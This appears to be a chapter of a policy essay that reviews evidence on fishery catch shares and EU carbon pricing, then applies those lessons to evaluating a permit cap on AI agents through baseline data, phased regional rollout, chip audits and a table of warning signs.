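*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 121 fisheries that had adopted catch shares by 2003 with about 11,000 that had not. It counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 percent of its highest recorded catch. By 2003 about 27 percent of the world's fisheries had collapsed, but the rate among those with catch shares was about half that of the others.

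The first estimate was that catch shares lowered the chance of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. More careful comparisons, including some within the same ecosystem or species, put the reduction at about 7 points, plus roughly half a point for each year the shares had been in place. The collapse rate in other fisheries was rising by about half a point a year, so catch shares seemed to stop that rise in the fisheries that used them.

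The main objection is selection bias. Governments may give catch shares to healthier fisheries, which would have done better anyway. Costello and colleagues raised this problem themselves, but they thought the fisheries that adopted catch shares had been heading for collapse at about the same rate as the others.

Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, studied more than 7,000 fisheries and found that those that later adopted quotas were already becoming less likely to collapse, relative to the rest, before the quotas began. These fisheries also tended to be in richer countries with stronger legal systems. Allowing for such differences reduced the estimated benefit of quotas from 10.1 to 7.0 percentage points. The benefit was small for the first 10 to 15 years and reached 21 points after 26 years.

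To account for differences they could not measure, Isaksen and Richter also looked at whether neighbouring countries had tradable permits for things like forests, water or pollution. A neighbour's forestry permits make a government more likely to adopt fishing quotas but should have no direct effect on that government's fish stocks. The estimated benefit was 13 to 15 points in two versions of this analysis. In the version with the most control variables, quotas appeared to increase collapses by 7.6 points, although the margin of error included zero. The benefit is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

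Catches are also an imperfect measure of how many fish are in the sea, since a strict quota reduces the catch even if the stock is recovering. Isaksen and Richter describe smaller studies that used estimates of the stock itself, and most of them found no clear effect on its average size. This may be because the total limit affects the stock more than how the regulator divides it. *Effects of Management Tactics on Meeting Conservation Objectives*, which covers groundfish in western North America, reports that fisheries there generally met their targets with or without catch shares, as long as the total limit followed scientific advice and officials enforced it.

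### Longer seasons but not always higher prices

The evidence that catch shares change how people fish is stronger. *Slowing the race to fish* describes a 2017 study in which Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith matched each of 39 US fisheries with a similar fishery that had no catch shares, and compared the two before and after the switch to catch shares. With catch shares, fishers spread their catch over an extra month on average, according to KPBS's *The Race To Fish Slows Down* (2017).

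Some seasons became shorter, mostly for cheaper fish that crews catch alongside more valuable ones. In New England, for example, the cod season grew longer while the haddock season shrank (Birkenbach 2018, *More Value From the Same Fish*), so a study of cod alone would have missed the shorter haddock season.

In *Do Catch Shares Increase Prices?*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and colleagues tested the expectation that a longer season lets crews sell more fresh fish at higher prices. Prices rose in some of the same 39 fisheries and fell in others. Earlier studies had reported large increases, such as 22 to 34 percent for halibut in British Columbia. Many of them only compared prices before and after catch shares began, so they could not rule out other causes, such as rising demand.

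An evaluator also has to look for side effects. Mongabay (2017) reports that the number of groundfish boats in the north-eastern United States fell from 601 to 450 after catch shares began, and that about 20 percent of fishing businesses received roughly 85 percent of the earnings.

### French factories in the carbon market

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that treats similar companies differently. The EU's carbon market covers any site that can burn fuel at a rate of 20 megawatts or more. A company with one 25-megawatt site and one 5-megawatt site is therefore in the market, while a company with two 15-megawatt sites can stay out, even though both total 30 megawatts.

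Colmer and colleagues matched 149 French manufacturers in the market with similar ones outside it, using data from 2000, before the EU had settled the plan. They then subtracted the change in the outside companies' emissions from the change in the covered companies' emissions. If covered companies cut emissions by 20 percent and the others by 6 percent, they would attribute 14 percentage points to the market. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changes both groups' emissions equally, such as a recession.

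The market reduced the covered companies' emissions by 14 percent in 2005–2007 and by 16 percent in 2008–2012. The companies had no detectable loss of output or jobs and showed no sign of having moved their emissions elsewhere. They had mostly invested in cleaner equipment.

Even after matching, covered companies emitted about 2.6 times as much as their partners in 2000, and 103 of the 252 had no suitable partner. But the two groups' emissions followed similar paths until trading began, which makes the comparison more believable. The result may not apply elsewhere, since similar studies found a reduction in Norway but none in Germany.

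### What 80 studies found

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 carbon taxes and carbon markets. On average, emissions were 10.4 percent lower than they would have been without the policy. The estimate for the EU's market was 7.3 percent.

Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the average too high. Only about 30 percent of the estimates were precise enough to detect a realistic effect, and the average of those was lower, at 6.8 percent. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues also judged that 46 percent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, for example because they used a poor comparison group. Leaving these out hardly changed the average.

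Green (2021) reviewed 37 studies in *Does Carbon Pricing Reduce Emissions?* and was more sceptical, finding reductions of 0 to 2 percent a year. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues call their own figures substantially larger, but Green's annual reductions add up. Cutting emissions by 1 percent a year lowers them by nearly 10 percent in a decade, so the two reviews may disagree less than they seem to.

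The largest reduction, 21 percent, was in the north-eastern US power market, where an allowance cost only about 3 dollars. Cheap shale gas arrived at about the same time, and researchers may not have completely separated its effect from that of the cap. The review found no evaluation of 18 of the 38 schemes that existed by 2015.

### Why a 47 percent fall is not the market's effect

To support AI permits, Christoph notes that emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by roughly 47 percent. In 2026 the European Commission went further, saying the system had "halved" emissions in the sectors it covers, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026).

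The 47 percent compares 2023 emissions with 2005 emissions, not with what they would have been in 2023 without the market, so it also reflects many other changes over those years. S&P Global (2024) reports that covered emissions fell by 15.5 percent in 2023 alone, mainly because of new wind and solar power. Enerdata adds that hydroelectric and nuclear output recovered and that heavy industry produced less. In Germany, industrial emissions fell by 5.5 percent in 2025, which the country's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes largely to a weak economy.

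In 2023 emissions were 53 percent of their 2005 level, a fall of 47 percentage points. If the market made them 7.3 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, they would have been 53/0.927, or about 57 percent of the 2005 level, without it. By this rough calculation, the market would account for only 4 of the 47 points. If it instead lowered emissions by the 16 percent that Colmer and colleagues found in France, it would account for 10.

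Both estimates come mostly from years when allowances were cheap, so the market may account for more of the fall by now. The carbon price also helped wind and solar power compete with coal. But most of the 47 percent fall probably had other causes, including subsidies for renewable energy.

With agents, the same mistake could make a cap look useless. If demand grew by half, to 1.8 million agents, while the cap stayed at 1 million, the number running would not change from one year to the next. But the cap would be keeping 800,000 agents from running.

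### What the successful systems had in common

In the systems that worked, the regulator set a limit below what people would otherwise have used and could enforce it. The EU's first emissions allowances became almost worthless because there were too many of them. A government could also issue too many permits for agents, whose numbers are harder to predict than emissions.

Regulators of carbon emissions and fishing can measure something close to the harm, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted or fish caught. The number of AI agents is a rougher measure of harm, and the count misses many agents on private machines.

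French manufacturers could comply by investing in cleaner equipment, as the policy intended, but deployers can comply by running faster agents, which doesn't help supervisors unless faster agents need more permits. Deployers can also move agents abroad far more easily than manufacturers can move factories, so the French finding of no leakage is weak evidence that a cap on agents would cause none.

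Fishers have a reason to want a catch limit that works, because if the stock recovers, the total catch can rise and each share becomes more valuable. Costello and colleagues consider this a main reason catch shares prevent collapse. As this explanation predicts, Isaksen and Richter found larger benefits where people could trade their quota and the law protected property well. But a deployer's permit would gain value mainly from scarcity, whether or not the cap reduced harm. Deployers might support a cap because it kept out competitors, but they would have little reason to care whether supervisors could cope.

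Governments also had more time to judge the older systems. Fish stocks took more than a decade to respond clearly, and studies of carbon prices over longer periods tend to find larger reductions in emissions. Agents change too quickly for a government to wait that long, but supervisors' attention doesn't need years to recover as fish stocks do. If a cap relieves overloaded supervisors, they should catch more mistakes within months, and a year without improvement would be good evidence that the cap is failing.

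### Before the cap starts

The evaluator needs records from before the policy. Colmer and colleagues could study France because it already surveyed factories' fuel use, while most European countries had no good emissions data from before 2005. For two years before capping agents, the government could collect monthly figures on sessions, their average speed, tokens produced and chips in use. With only one figure from before the cap, the evaluator couldn't tell whether two groups were already diverging, as the fisheries were.

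These figures should not determine who gets free permits, or deployers would exaggerate them, and the cap would later seem to have removed agents that never existed.

The government also has to measure the harm. To measure how well supervision works, inspectors can use the same planted mistakes that help them set the cap. If supervisors catch 70 percent of these before the cap starts, the evaluator could announce in advance that the cap must raise this to at least 80 percent within a year. Publishing the target and the method beforehand makes it harder for officials to choose a flattering measure later.

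### Phasing in the cap

If a government caps every agent on the same day, evaluators will have no uncapped regions to compare with the capped ones. It could instead start in half the country and add the rest a year later. It should choose the first regions by lottery rather than ask for volunteers, because the regions with the fewest problems would probably volunteer first.

Suppose the country has 20 regions with 60,000 agents each. Ten regions receive 50,000 permits each, and the other ten have no cap for a year. At the end of the year, the capped regions have 50,000 agents each and the others have 72,000. The number fell by 10,000 in the capped regions and rose by 12,000 in the others, so the cap appears to have lowered the number of agents by 22,000 per region.

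That would be wrong if some agents had only moved. For example, if 4,000 of the agents in each uncapped region had come from a capped one, every region would have had 68,000 agents without the cap.

| | Capped region | Uncapped region |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the start | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Agents after a year | 50,000 | 72,000 |
| Agents after a year if nobody had a cap | 68,000 | 68,000 |
| True effect of the cap | −18,000 | +4,000 |

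Each capped region reduces the number of agents in the country by only 14,000, not 22,000. The evaluator can reduce this error by counting each agent where its deployer does business instead of where its server is.

Phasing in the cap by sector would also help, since companies can't easily switch sectors. But sectors differ more than regions do. If demand for agents grew faster in hospitals than in insurance, the evaluator could mistake the difference for an effect of the cap. Comparing many narrow sectors, and checking that their numbers moved together before the cap, would make this mistake less likely.

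Another option is to exempt small deployers, such as those with fewer than 100 agents, and compare companies just above and below the line. This resembles the French study, but a company can stay below the line by splitting its agents among subsidiaries, which is much harder to do with a furnace. A sudden increase in companies with 99 agents would show that the comparison had failed.

### Checking the permit count

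Permit records show only the agents that deployers declare, so the evaluator should compare them with chip sales and electricity use. At the June benchmark's rates, 1 million permitted agents need about 17,400 GB300 chips. If sales and customs records show 30,000 of these chips in the country, the other 12,600 could run about 725,000 agents without permits. Those chips could instead be training models, serving foreign customers or standing idle.

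Electricity use can help show whether the extra chips are idle. They and the servers around them would draw about 24 megawatts at full load and much less when idle. If the chips are busy, inspectors can ask their owners for training records. Because the number of agents per chip varies so much, the evaluator should pay more attention to changes in chips per permit than to any single figure, and should seek an explanation for a sudden rise even if nobody knows the correct ratio.

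Undercover tests can show whether hosts check permits, which the records can't. Inspectors could pose as customers and try to start agents with no permit, an expired one or one copied from somebody else. They should choose hosts at random, because testing only suspicious ones would exaggerate how often checks fail.

If 12 of 200 attempts succeed, the failure rate is 6 percent, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Even if none succeed, the true rate could be as high as 1.5 percent. These tests can't reach people who run agents on their own machines and don't sell to anyone. For them, the government would need random inspections or anonymous surveys, and both would probably miss some agents.

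### Warning signs

Some problems will appear in the regulator's data long before a full evaluation is ready.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price near zero | Too many permits, or many agents running without them | Withdraw unused permits, or improve enforcement |
| Fewer agents but more output | Agents have become faster or more capable | Require more permits for faster agents, or lower the cap |
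| Chip purchases growing faster than permits | Hidden agents, more training or stockpiling | Audit the largest buyers and compare their electricity use |
| High permit price while many permits sit unused | A large holder is keeping permits off the market | Lease out idle permits automatically and limit long-term ownership |
| Fewer agents at home but more spending on foreign AI services | Leakage | Require permits for foreign agents that serve domestic customers |
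| Many agents running just below a speed limit | Deployers are exploiting a step in the permit rules | Make the number of permits rise smoothly with speed |
| Full compliance but supervisors miss more mistakes | The cap is too high, or agents' work has become harder | Lower the cap or limit the number of agents per supervisor |
| Small deployers disappearing | Permits are too expensive or hard to get | Sell some permits hourly, with a limit for each buyer |

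Several of these signs have more than one possible cause, and the wrong response can make things worse. For example, if the permit price is near zero because deployers want fewer agents, many chips will be idle, and the regulator can safely withdraw permits. If it is near zero because deployers are running agents without permits, the chips will be busy. Withdrawing permits would then raise costs for honest deployers and give them a stronger reason to cheat, so the regulator should find the hidden agents first.
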